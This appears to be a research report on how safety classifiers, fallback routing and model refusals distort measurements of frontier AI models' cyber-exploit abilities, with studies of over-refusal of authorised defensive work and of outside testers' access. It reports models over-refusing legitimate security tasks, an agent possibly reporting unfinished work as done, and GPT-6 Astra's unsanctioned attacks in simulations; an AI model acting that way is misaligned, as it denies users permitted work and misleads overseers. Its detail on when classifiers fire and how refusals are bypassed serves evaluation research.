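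The rate is high because the classifiers are meant to catch a wide range of cyber requests, including many low-risk ones. In a later explanation of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic classes cyber requests as prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use or benign. The high-risk group includes exploit development and penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses). Anthropic blocks these because it cannot yet give access only to people with a legitimate purpose. It would prefer to allow most low-risk requests, such as finding flaws that other tools already find, but it blocks a large fraction of them to leave a safety margin, which is wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Even a fairly mild test such as CyberGym can therefore trigger the classifiers.

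If almost every run falls back to Opus 4.8, the differences in the table show roughly how much capability the safeguards remove on each test. They remove most of the model's ability to write Firefox exploits but very little of its ability to reproduce known flaws, because Opus 4.8 is nearly as good at reproducing them.

Opus 4.8 reproduced 78.1% of the CyberGym flaws and crashed 61.5% of the OSS-Fuzz targets. It is much weaker at the last part of the work, turning a crash into a reliable exploit. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning capabilities to complete the high-risk requests, which is too strong as a general statement.

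"Nearly identical" is also an inference, and the true score could be higher or lower than Opus 4.8's. On ExploitBench, the stronger model works for an average of 27 turns, out of at most 300, before being flagged. Opus 4.8 could build on any early steps completed in those turns, or it could be left with an approach that it can't finish. The flagged and unflagged runs total 410, the same as the number of test runs for Mythos 5 (41 vulnerabilities, five trials, two ways of prompting), so Anthropic may have applied Fable 5's classifiers to those records without ever letting Opus 4.8 take over.

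Opus 4.8 also has safeguards. Anthropic recommends it for blocked dual-use work with access through the Cyber Verification Program, which suggests that an ordinary customer would run into further blocks. The ExploitBench scores in the table come from runs with all safeguards off, so they are more likely to overstate than understate what Fable 5 with fallback can do for someone without special access.

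#### The API blocks by default

Whether fallback happens depends on the product. In Anthropic's web, desktop and mobile apps, a flagged request goes to Opus 4.8 automatically and the user sees which model answered. The Messages API, which developers and most testers use, blocks the request by default and returns a reason. The developer has to opt in to fallback or program it separately. Some other Anthropic interfaces always fall back, with no option to turn this off.

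The same weights can therefore produce three different results on one benchmark. On CyberGym, Mythos 5 reproduces 83.8% of the flaws, and Fable 5 with fallback should come close to 78%. With the API's default settings, most runs would end at the first flag, and the score could be close to zero if the flags come before the model triggers the flaw. In this example, switching on fallback changes the score far more than replacing Opus 4.8 with Mythos 5. A published score for "Fable 5 through the API" is hard to interpret unless the tester states the fallback setting.

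#### A measured pair on Terminal-Bench

Anthropic did publish scores for both configurations on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the test of command-line work. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%, all with the same harness and effort setting. In 20.9% of trials, Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8, which handled the rest of the run.

If the flagged tasks were typical, this much fallback should have lowered the score by about 1.1 points, which is 20.9% of Mythos 5's 5.3-point lead over Opus 4.8. The observed drop was 3.7 points. By the fallback formula, that implies Mythos 5 would score about 18 points higher on the flagged trials than Fable 5 did after falling back to Opus 4.8. As with Mercor's results, the cause could be that Mythos 5 has a larger lead over Opus 4.8 on the flagged tasks, or that the model changed mid-run.

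Chance could also explain much of it. Each model had about 445 trials, five for each of 89 tasks. If the trials were independent, the 95% interval for the difference between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 would run from about −1 to 8 points. The difference is in the expected direction, but the estimate of 18 points is very imprecise.

The two configurations score almost the same on tests that contain little to trigger the classifiers. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests repairing real software, Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Fable 5 scored 80%. On OSWorld-Verified, which tests using a desktop computer, both scored 85.0%. This supports the idea that the two products have the same general ability and that the gap on cyber tests comes from the safeguards.

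#### What changed with Fable 5.1

Anthropic released the next pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, on 1 September 2026, again with identical weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for this pair has no separate cyber scores for Fable 5.1 either. Flagged requests still go to Opus 4.8 on most interfaces, and Anthropic again concludes that the public model performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks.

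The underlying model improved in the meantime. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 produced working Firefox exploits in 98.0% of trials, up from 88.4%, and averaged 12.61 steps on ExploitBench, up from 10.75. If Anthropic's inference is right, the public got none of this improvement because the fallback model stayed the same.

Fable 5.1's Firefox score with safeguards on depends heavily on the fallback model. Claude Opus 5, which is newer than Opus 4.8, built working exploits in 52.4% of the Firefox trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. If Fable 5.1 fell back to Opus 5 and no further safeguard intervened, its score could be about six times as high with no change to its own weights. Opus 5 took over some flagged requests when Vals AI tested Fable 5.1 on other benchmarks, so testers need to check which fallback their own runs use.

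Anthropic also changed the classifiers to let Fable 5.1 search for vulnerabilities in source code at every level of access. They still block the same search in compiled programs, which Anthropic considers more typical of attackers. They interrupt ordinary defensive programming less often than Fable 5's classifiers did at launch, but more often than Opus 5's do.

This makes the comparison with Opus 4.8 less reliable for tests that begin with a search through source code. On OSS-Fuzz, Fable 5.1 might now find a flaw itself and get credit for the crash, triggering the classifiers only when it starts on the exploit. Mythos 5.1 crashed 78.7% of the targets and Opus 4.8 crashed 61.5%, so Fable 5.1 could score noticeably higher than Opus 4.8 on crashes. Anthropic says its classifiers still fire consistently across all the cyber evaluations, but it does not say when they fire during an OSS-Fuzz run.

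Anthropic has also added ExploitGym to its tests, using a version with 869 tasks instead of the 898 that Wang and colleagues used. In Anthropic's version, the model being tested also judges its own exploits. Counts from this version are therefore not directly comparable with the 157 and 120 from May.

Anthropic has an interest in these results because the claim that Fable 5 adds no cyber capability beyond Opus 4.8 supports its decision to release the model. This is less of a concern for the Mythos 5 scores, which weaken the company's case that the model is safe to sell. Publishing results for Fable 5 with fallback enabled on the same four tests would remove most of the doubt, and Anthropic is well placed to do so.

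### OpenAI's completion rates

Unlike the Anthropic comparison, OpenAI's figures separate the effect of the safeguards around a model from the effect of the model's own refusals. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two levels of access for approved defenders. Daybreak Blue offers general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the system-level safeguards that screen cyber requests in ordinary use. Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for cybersecurity, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built from Sol.

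To compare the model with safeguards on and off, OpenAI created an internal test, the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate. It measures how often a model responds to requests about subjects such as exploit chains, login bypasses and privilege escalation (gaining more rights on a system than the user should have).

| Model | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Ordinary, system-level safeguards on | 1.5% |
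| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue, system-level safeguards off | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Only the first two rows compare the same weights. Removing the system-level safeguards from Sol raised the completion rate by half a percentage point, which could be a single request in a set of 200. OpenAI does not give the set's size, so even the direction of the change is uncertain.

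All but 0.5 of the 93.5 points between 1.5% and 95% appear only when OpenAI changes the model itself. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* gave those two figures but not the 2.0%, so a reader could easily think that the guardrails account for the whole gap.

OpenAI published an example in which a user asked for a tool that gets past the password store on a Mac and decrypts the browser's cookies. Sol declined in almost the same words with and without its system-level safeguards, because both refusals came from the model itself and not from the surrounding filter. GPT-5.5-Cyber also declined, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber began to answer.

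The system-level safeguards may still be effective. When two layers each stop nearly all of the same requests, removing either one alone changes very little. To measure the outer layer properly, OpenAI would have to put its ordinary filters around GPT-5.6-Cyber and repeat the test. If the completion rate fell from 95% to 5%, for example, the filters would be very effective on these requests, even though they appear to do almost nothing around Sol. OpenAI did not publish results for that combination.

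OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber both to refuse less than Sol and to be better at particular tasks, such as finding unknown vulnerabilities and building chains of exploits. The completion rate probably reflects mainly the change in refusals, since it counts responses and does not test whether the code works. Results on a benchmark that scores working exploits combine the effects of both changes.

#### More answers, but not always better results

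The benchmark results do not follow the order of the completion rates. OpenAI described them in words and charts, and they vary by task:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| ExploitGym | GPT-5.6-Cyber outperforms both Sol and GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| Finding unknown flaws and judging their severity | GPT-5.6-Cyber outperforms Sol with Daybreak Blue access |
| Finding flaws and writing reports on them | Sol outperforms GPT-5.6-Cyber, and both improve on GPT-5.5-Cyber |
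| ExploitBench, 300 turns | Sol with Daybreak Blue access performs best |
| ExploitBench, 600 turns | The gap between Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber narrows |

Sol beat GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench, although it completes only 2.0% of the advanced requests and GPT-5.6-Cyber completes 95.0%. OpenAI considers ExploitBench harder than ExploitGym because more of the target's protections stay on and the agent gets less information about the flaw. Sol also used fewer tokens for its solutions. GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason at greater length, which may be why it caught up somewhat when OpenAI doubled the number of turns. The ranking at 300 turns therefore partly reflects efficiency, and a tester who allowed more turns might see little difference between the models.

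OpenAI believes that GPT-5.6-Cyber lost points on report writing because it sometimes wrote shorter and less detailed reports. The lower score does not necessarily mean that it found fewer or less serious vulnerabilities.

OpenAI tested its own products and published the results in an announcement that was also meant to attract customers to the new model. It has not released the requests behind the completion rate, and outsiders cannot check how it decided that a request was complete. It did publish two results in which the new model did worse than the existing one, which makes it less likely that it chose results purely for promotion. The completion rates are still best read as a rough ranking on one company's set of requests.

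### How the three comparisons fit together

The results seem to conflict at first. System-level filters reduced GPT-5.5's successes on ExploitGym from 120 to zero, but removing such filters from GPT-5.6 Sol hardly changed its completion rate. Sol then did best on an exploit benchmark, even though it refuses almost every request in OpenAI's other test.

The conflict disappears once the steps between a request and a working exploit are separated. Let p be the share of requests that pass the system-level safeguards, r the share of those that the model attempts instead of refusing, and k the share of attempts that work. If a blocked request simply fails, with no fallback, then

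- the score with safeguards on is p × r × k
- the score in a safeguards-off test is r × k
- the completion rate is p × r with safeguards on, and r with them off.

Underlying capability is close to k if the tasks the model attempts are typical of all the tasks. None of the three measurements gives k directly unless the model attempts nearly every task.

For GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym, p was zero, so the public score was zero whatever the values of r and k. The team tested GPT-5.4 only without filters. The model declined 36 of 898 tasks, so r was 96%, and it succeeded on 54 of the other 862, so k was about 6%. Almost all of its failures were on tasks it had agreed to try.

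For Sol on the completion test, r was only 2.0%. Dividing the 1.5% by r gives a p of 75%. If the difference is real, the filters stopped about a quarter of the few requests that Sol would have answered. The test provides no information about k.

These values depend on the set of requests as well as the model. Sol did best on ExploitBench, which it could hardly have done if it had also refused 98% of those tasks, so it must have attempted a far larger share of them than of the requests in the completion test. The difference is probably due to the kind of work involved. ExploitBench gives the agent a specific vulnerable program in an isolated environment, while OpenAI's example of a request that Sol refuses even with Daybreak Blue access is penetration testing of production systems. A model trained to avoid clear harm would be more likely to refuse that request because real users depend on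 those systems.

OpenAI has not published Sol's refusal count on ExploitBench, so this explanation is an inference. The comparisons also use different models. OpenAI may have trained Sol, the newer model, to refuse more often than GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, in which case some of the contrast with ExploitGym would come from that training rather than from the requests.

The calculation for Fable 5 includes fallback, so a flagged request can still succeed. This is why nearly total blocking gives GPT-5.5 a score of zero on ExploitGym but gives Fable 5 an expected score of about 78% on CyberGym. The difference between these scores is very weak evidence of which company's filters are stricter.

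GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specially trained model, does better on ExploitGym than its general counterpart, Sol. Its lead could come from a higher r, a higher k or both. OpenAI could separate the two effects by reporting how many tasks each model declined and comparing the models only on tasks both attempted. If Sol declined as few ExploitGym tasks as GPT-5.4 did, fewer refusals could add at most about four percentage points, and any lead beyond that would have to come from skill.

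## Refusal studies on ordinary access and on open-weight models

All three comparisons needed a developer's help, because only the developer can remove the safeguards around a closed model. Researchers without that help can either count how often a model refuses on ordinary access or test open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run without a provider's filter. Counting refusals measures p × r, the share of requests that the model answers, but not k, the share of attempts that work.

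### Refusals of defensive work

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The organisers had authorised all of this work, so every refusal was a mistake. The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and the open-weight Llama-3.3-70B refused 6.6%. All three models date from 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to current models.

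The team searched the prompts for 11 words that attackers often use, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell". The models refused 30.5% of the prompts with such a word and 11.2% of those without. The two groups contained different requests, so part of the difference may come from the tasks rather than the words. The rates imply that only about 118 prompts contained one of the words and that these account for about 36 of the 291 refusals, so seven out of eight refusals had some other trigger. Campbell and colleagues could predict refusals well from a numerical summary of a prompt's whole meaning, but hardly better than chance from the listed words and claims of authorisation. A tester who only replaces these words would probably still get most of the refusals.

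Students who said they were authorised or on the defending team were refused more often (21.8%) than those who did not (11.6%). When a prompt had both an attack word and a claim of authorisation, the refusal rate was 50%, but judging by the published percentages, this group had only about ten prompts. When the researchers rewrote refused prompts to remove the claim, the rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that fall could be chance, since a refused prompt may pass on a second try unchanged, and the researchers could have estimated how much by resending the original prompts.

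The models most often refused requests for system hardening (43.8%), which means closing off weaknesses in a machine's configuration, and malware analysis (34.3%). They refused no log analysis requests. A test of defensive skill can therefore understate a model's ability, just as a test of attacks can. For example, an agent responding to a break-in might have to analyse the malware and then harden the system. If these refusal rates applied and the refusals were independent, it would attempt both steps in only 37% of runs (0.657 × 0.562), however good it is at them. An agent may not try rephrasing a refused question as a student could, and Campbell and colleagues warn that it might even report the job as finished.

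The software counted refusals by searching the answers for set phrases, which makes the breakdown by task less reliable. One of the phrases was "potentially malicious", which a helpful analysis of malware might also contain. Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand and judged 35% to be refusals, while the software had flagged 50%. The team concluded that its published rates are upper bounds.

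That conclusion may be wrong for the overall rate. The software flagged only 12.2% of the full set, so a sample with 50% flagged was probably balanced on purpose. Software and researchers agreed on 80% of the sample. They disagreed on 35 of the 100 flagged answers, which were not refusals, and on 5 of the 100 unflagged ones, which were. If the error rates were the same in the full set, false alarms and missed refusals would almost cancel out, and the true rate would still be about 12%. The true rate for malware analysis, where false alarms are most likely, could be well below 34.3%.

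### A 42% refusal rate that came from overloaded servers

Erdem found almost the opposite in May 2026. In 400 simulated attacks, no model kept refusing after being reminded that the work was authorised. Four models each attacked the same practice server 100 times. The server had three deliberate weaknesses: a web shop that accepted database commands typed into its search function, a guessable password for remote login, and a file server that gave anyone a list of credentials. The instructions described the job as an authorised penetration test. If a model refused in either of the first two steps, the harness repeated that the work was authorised. A later refusal ended the run.

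An earlier draft reported a 42% refusal rate for Claude Sonnet 4 because 42 of its 100 runs contained at least one response that the harness logged as a refusal. Erdem withdrew the claim after reading the full logs. All 91 logged refusals, out of 1,135 calls, contained the same error message from Anthropic's overloaded servers. They arrived after about half a second, while real answers took two to five seconds. In one run, Claude had already carried out four steps of the attack under the same instructions when the fifth call failed.

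The overload errors changed the results substantially. Claude exploited all three weaknesses in 61 of 100 runs, compared with 85 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. But it succeeded in all 58 runs that had no overload error, so without the errors it might have ranked first. The comparison is not exact, because the harness ran Claude with a setting that makes its output more random. Over the seven hours of testing, Claude's success rate at breaking into the web shop fell from 84% in the first 50 runs to 54% in the last 50. This decline coincided with a capacity shortage that other developers reported at the time. A reader could easily mistake it for the effect of a safeguard, because providers can restrict an account after suspicious activity.

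The accuracy of a refusal rate measured through a public API depends on how well responses are sorted, so the log should record refusals and service errors separately. If a study does not publish that breakdown, readers can check which requests failed, since overload affects harmless and risky requests alike, while a safeguard should mostly affect risky ones. Overload errors also cluster in time, although an account limit can produce the same pattern.

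A model can also score low because it stops too early or runs out of steps, rather than because of safeguards or server problems. The open-weight model qwen2.5-coder:14b completed the whole attack in only 25 runs, mainly because it declared the job finished too early in 52 others. In 23 runs, GPT-4o-mini reached its 25-step limit before exploiting everything.

The lack of refusals is weak evidence about current models. The target was easy, three of the four models were small, and the fourth, Claude Sonnet 4, dates from 2025. Every run also presented the task as authorised, so the study cannot show whether the models would have refused without that framing.

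The two studies' findings on authorisation also seem to conflict. Claiming to be authorised went with more refusals in the student competition but with none in Erdem's study. This could be because the students added the claim to a single question, as someone trying to trick the model might, while Erdem put it in the standing instructions for a whole job. The studies also used different models and counted refusals differently, so neither can settle the question.

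### When refusing is the right answer

A low refusal rate is good only if the requests are legitimate. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, built a web-security benchmark that counts both refusals that should happen and refusals that should not. They sort targets into three groups:

- **Red:** government, healthcare, power grid and transport systems, where an agent should always refuse to help with an attack.
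- **Green:** obvious practice targets, such as CTF servers and dummy sites on the user's own machine, where it should always help.
- **Yellow:** everything else, where the decision depends on the context.

The red group is strict enough that even a hospital's own security staff would get a refusal. Jones and colleagues defend this by arguing that an agent cannot reliably check whether a user has permission, and that a mistake could cause physical harm. They present the list as a starting point. They also want the agent to inspect the target before deciding, because it cannot tell from a web address alone whether the machine is a live system or a practice copy.

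The benchmark has 20 challenges with planted weaknesses, and each model tried each one five times. In one version, the agent sees a bare dummy page under the address of a real organisation, such as an electricity company. The agent should look at the page, notice that it is a dummy, and help. In a second version, the planted page sits inside a realistic copy of the organisation's website, and the agent should look and then refuse.

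| Model | Refused dummy sites (should help) | Refused realistic sites (should refuse) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 62% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 100% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99% | 5% or less |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 5% or less |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | 5% or less |

Most models refused dummy sites more often than realistic ones, the opposite of what they should have done. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all the dummy sites but none of the realistic ones. Jones and colleagues wanted agents to refuse after examining the target, but this happened in only 18 of the 800 runs on realistic sites. Even GPT-5.2 examined the target first in only 13 of its 62 refusals.

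However, the instructions changed along with the websites. For the dummy sites, the team told the agent to find a weakness and exploit it as far as possible. For the realistic sites, the team described a formal security assessment with limits on what the agent could test. When the team later asked models why they had gone ahead, many of the answers mentioned those limits. The drop from 100% to 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 could therefore come mostly from the wording of the instructions. Running both sets of instructions on both kinds of site would separate the two effects.

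A third version used nine live websites, and the agent could only explore them and write a plan for testing. GPT-5.2 refused 13% of these tasks, Nemotron refused 4% and the other six models refused none. In a separate check, the models identified the live sites as real in 44% to 98% of cases, so most of them could recognize the sites as real and still complied. Planning a test is a milder request than carrying one out, which probably explains some of the compliance.

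The results for the dummy sites matter most for measuring capability. Jones and colleagues calculate a utility score by multiplying a model's success rate on dummy sites at a local address by the share of tasks it agrees to attempt when the same sites appear under a real address. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 74% and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 13%. Dividing each score by the share of tasks the model agreed to attempt gives a success rate of roughly 85% for both, so they seem about equally able to find and exploit these weaknesses. A tester who gives practice targets realistic names could therefore report a very low score for a model that solves most tasks under a local address.

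### Open-weight models and their less restricted versions

Testing an open-weight model removes p from the calculation, but the model's own refusals remain. For many open models, other people have published modified versions that refuse less. Comparing a model with its modified version appears to directly measure how much safety training reduces performance.

David and Gervais (2026) made this comparison for four models in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*. Each official version was instruction-tuned, meaning that its developer had trained it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. The 30 tasks used small pieces of code with known defects. Depending on the task, the agent had to locate a flaw, check whether an attacker could reach it, trigger it, verify a fix or write a report. Both versions of each model had the same tools and budget, and each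 attempted every task five times.

| Model | Official version | Less restricted version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% | 14.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Neither version of Gemma 31B refused anything in these runs, so r was 100% for both and the 13-point difference in the first row was entirely in k. That difference therefore doesn't show that safety training hides capability. The official version usually read the right files but often failed to name the faulty part of the code. It named the expected function or variable in 41% of runs, compared with 81% for the modified version.

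To check whether the official versions were holding back without openly refusing, David and Gervais gave the same models ordinary coding tasks, which offered no safety reason to hold back. The modified Gemma versions had a large advantage there too, which suggests that they were simply better at this kind of work in this harness. The official 31B model still failed all 50 runs on a smaller set of tasks when told that the work was authorised.

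The other two pairs went in the opposite direction. The modified Llama had trouble using the tools, and David and Gervais classified 124 of its 150 runs as tool failures, compared with 35 for the official version. Modifying a model to refuse less may also change its ability to follow a format or plan several steps ahead, so they warn that the modified versions are "not clean causal counterfactuals" for the official ones. The success rates are also very low. A single success changes a rate by 0.7 percentage points, and the difference for Qwen (8 successes against 3) could easily be chance.

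A developer can make a closer comparison by modifying its own model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at OpenAI did this before the release of its open-weight model gpt-oss. They made one version that almost never refused unsafe requests and another with extra training in cybersecurity, to estimate the most a well-funded attacker could get from the model. The cybersecurity version still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated at the time as below its High level for cybersecurity.

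Removing refusals made little difference to the cyber scores because the original gpt-oss had never refused a cyber test. Removing them made a much larger difference in biology. The original refused to answer one set of questions about biological threats and so scored zero, while the modified version scored above the human expert baseline. Both results come from the same model, so how much refusals lower a score depends at least as much on the test as on the model. The cyber estimate is now mainly of historical interest. In 2025, every model Wallace and colleagues tested failed all their cyber ranges unless it had hints.

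### How far open models trail closed ones

Open-weight models also matter for policy because nobody can withdraw them or add safeguards after release. Defenders therefore want to know how soon open models will match today's best closed models. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the leading open models trailed by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

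AISI measures the gap between open-weight and closed models by finding the closed model with a similar score and comparing release dates. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts each, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On the cyber range The Last Ones, it got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI gives the range result less weight because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model in the comparison, trailed by five months on the short tasks. On the range, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best cyber models of its time.

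Safeguards hardly affected the open models in these tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, and AISI got past these refusals by retrying a few times. AISI does not state what access it had to the closed models. If filters lowered the closed models' scores, an open model would match a more recent closed model, and the gap between open and closed models would look smaller than it is.

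Suppose an open model released in July solves 40% of the tasks, and closed models from January, March and May would solve 40%, 50% and 60% without safeguards. The open model matches the January model, so it trails by six months. If the tester instead uses the public API, and filters block a fifth of the tasks that each closed model would have solved, the closed models score 32%, 40% and 48%. The open model then matches the March model, and the gap appears to be four months, although the models' abilities haven't changed.

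An open-weight model can appear more capable than a stronger model tested with strict filters. On ExploitGym, the open-weight GLM-5.1 had 4 successes, while GPT-5.5 had none with its default filters on and 120 without them. The filtered comparison would badly mislead a defender who wants to know how soon GPT-5.5's full ability might be available to anyone, without safeguards.

Filters could also distort the trend. If closed models had stricter filters in 2026 than in 2025 and the tester had only public access, the gap between closed and open models would appear to shrink even if open models were not catching up. There is no sign that this happened in AISI's tests, but AISI could rule it out by stating the access conditions for each closed model.

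Other choices in the test affect the gap in the opposite direction. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It also gave every model the same number of tokens, regardless of price. A full run on the range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus.

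The estimate also leaves out the largest recent jump in capability. GLM-5.2 at best matched closed models from February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 moved the frontier much further in April. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will follow them at the same pace.

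## How outside testers get a model with its safeguards off

Outside testers who want a closed model without its safeguards have to ask the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic can loosen restrictions for security professionals so that filters do not interrupt their defensive work, and they give a small number of evaluators special configurations to measure what a model can do. Many more people can apply for the access meant for defensive work, but the developers did not design it for measurement.

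### Access for defenders

ExploitGym used OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's newer tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, admit approved individuals and organisations that do authorised security work. OpenAI verifies their identity, monitors what they do, limits them to approved uses and requires legal attestations. Since 1 September, it has also required a hardware security key for every individual account, so that a stolen password alone is not enough to log in.

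Daybreak Blue removes the system-level safeguards but not the model's own refusals. OpenAI recommends it for finding vulnerabilities, reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking patches. Daybreak Red, which has specially trained models, is for vulnerability research, exploit validation and security testing.

Another safeguard may remain in both tiers. OpenAI strongly encourages Daybreak customers who use Codex to turn on auto-review, which examines any action that needs elevated permissions and can block it if it looks destructive. Testers should therefore record whether auto-review was on, as well as the tier, because it can block actions during a benchmark run even though the cyber classifiers are off.

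OpenAI's announcement has no rule on publishing test results. The ExploitGym team published its results from Trusted Access, but its paper had co-authors at OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is weak evidence of what a customer with no ties to those companies could publish.

Anthropic has two arrangements, the Cyber Verification Program for approved security research and the Mythos models for vetted partners. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes the safeguards on Mythos 5.1 as relaxed, so some may still be active. A partner's score could therefore be lower than Anthropic's published safeguards-off score.

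According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026), Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April because the model could quickly find and exploit critical flaws, while OpenAI chose a tiered release for GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI's approach lets more outsiders test the model, but many of them will get only a tier that still has some restrictions.

The US government has since become involved in deciding who gets access. In June, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners before any wider release, a source told Axios. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* later relayed a CNBC report that partner lists for Daybreak and for Anthropic's Project Glasswing would need explicit government approval. A White House official denied that the government approves AI releases and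 described participation as voluntary. But the administration had blocked Mythos 5 and Fable 5 over national security concerns and restored access only after weeks of negotiations, so companies may find it hard to refuse a voluntary request.

### Access for measurement

Among outside evaluators, AISI has the best-documented access. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that AISI, as a trusted testing partner, can disable developers' cyber classifiers to measure a model's underlying capability. AISI often gets the model before launch. Refusals learned in training remain unless the developer also supplies a version trained to refuse less.

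AISI publishes results under its own name, including some that were awkward for developers, such as GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks in simulations. Developers publish other AISI results. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that Anthropic reported AISI's independent tests in its own system card. It also found that some of the card's headline results depend on configurations unavailable through public APIs, so other researchers cannot repeat them.

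AISI's US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. On 5 May 2026, the department announced that Microsoft, Google and xAI would give government scientists new models before release to test for security flaws. *U.S. Will Test Frontier AI Before Release as Security Reviews Expand*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, adds that CAISI would test versions with guardrails removed and had renegotiated earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. That would make CAISI's access similar to AISI's, but an aggregator's summary is weak evidence.

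CAISI's testing methods are harder to establish. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the evaluations were voluntary and that CAISI's testing standards were unclear. The announcement then disappeared from the government's website without explanation, according to a Reuters story published by ARY News, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. The White House has also discussed a framework with OpenAI and Anthropic under which developers are asked to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. Semafor reported that the White House did not plan to publish the details.

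CAISI's freedom to publish is also in doubt. In June, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported that CAISI would probably keep evaluating models internally but might not be able to share its findings with the public. In July, AISI posted a joint assessment with CAISI of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, so CAISI's work could evidently still appear in some form. But the assessment found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed US models, and publishing that result doesn't show whether CAISI could publish an unwelcome one about an American model.

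Private companies such as Irregular test models for developers. OpenAI (2026) lists Irregular among its external cybersecurity testing partners and says that the recent tests used reduced safeguards. Irregular has published an assessment of GPT-6 Astra under its own name. But these companies' business depends on developers giving them models, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with developers.

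OpenAI gave four other organisations much deeper access in autumn 2026. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire can receive model checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different points in training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it committed to independent assessments of its safety controls. The assessors will study alignment and safeguards. Goodfire, for example, will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will also publish its findings. None of the four will test hacking ability under these agreements, so outsiders do not yet get a better measure of the models' cyber capability from them.

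### Why defender access may not be enough for measurement

Refusals matter more to a tester than to a defender using Daybreak Blue. The defender needs a model that helps with most of their work, and if it refuses one request in twenty, they can rephrase the request or do that part by hand. For the tester, those refusals may fall on the tasks that show the most dangerous ability. In the notation used earlier, Blue removes the filters' effect, p, but the score is still r × k, where r is the share of requests the model attempts and k is the share of attempts that work.

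Daybreak Red raises r by using a different model, so its score cannot be used as Sol's. To measure Sol's k, a tester needs a version of Sol that differs only in its refusals.

Customers mostly get models that OpenAI has already released or is about to release, so their findings come too late to easily change the release decision or the safeguards. Defender access is also limited to approved uses. An application to protect a company's own software may not cover running 898 exploit tasks against other people's software, and OpenAI could treat the tester's traffic as a breach of the terms.

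OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to run security work without access to the open internet, specify the permitted systems and review what the agent does. These precautions are sensible for a defender, but they also change the conditions of a test. A tester who wants to know what a determined attacker could do may need to allow more tools or longer runs, and must then control the added risk in some other way.

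Despite these limits, defender access works well for research on tests such as ExploitGym, where GPT-5.4 rarely refused once the filters were off. It works least well for requests such as those in OpenAI's completion test, which Sol almost always declined.

### Levels of access and what they allow a tester to conclude

Test reports often say that an evaluator had "early access" or "special access" without specifying what that access included. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes describing access along three dimensions: what the tester can do with the model, what information the developer discloses, and how much time the tester gets. The paper combines these into three access levels.

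| Level | Access to the model | Time | What a tester can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
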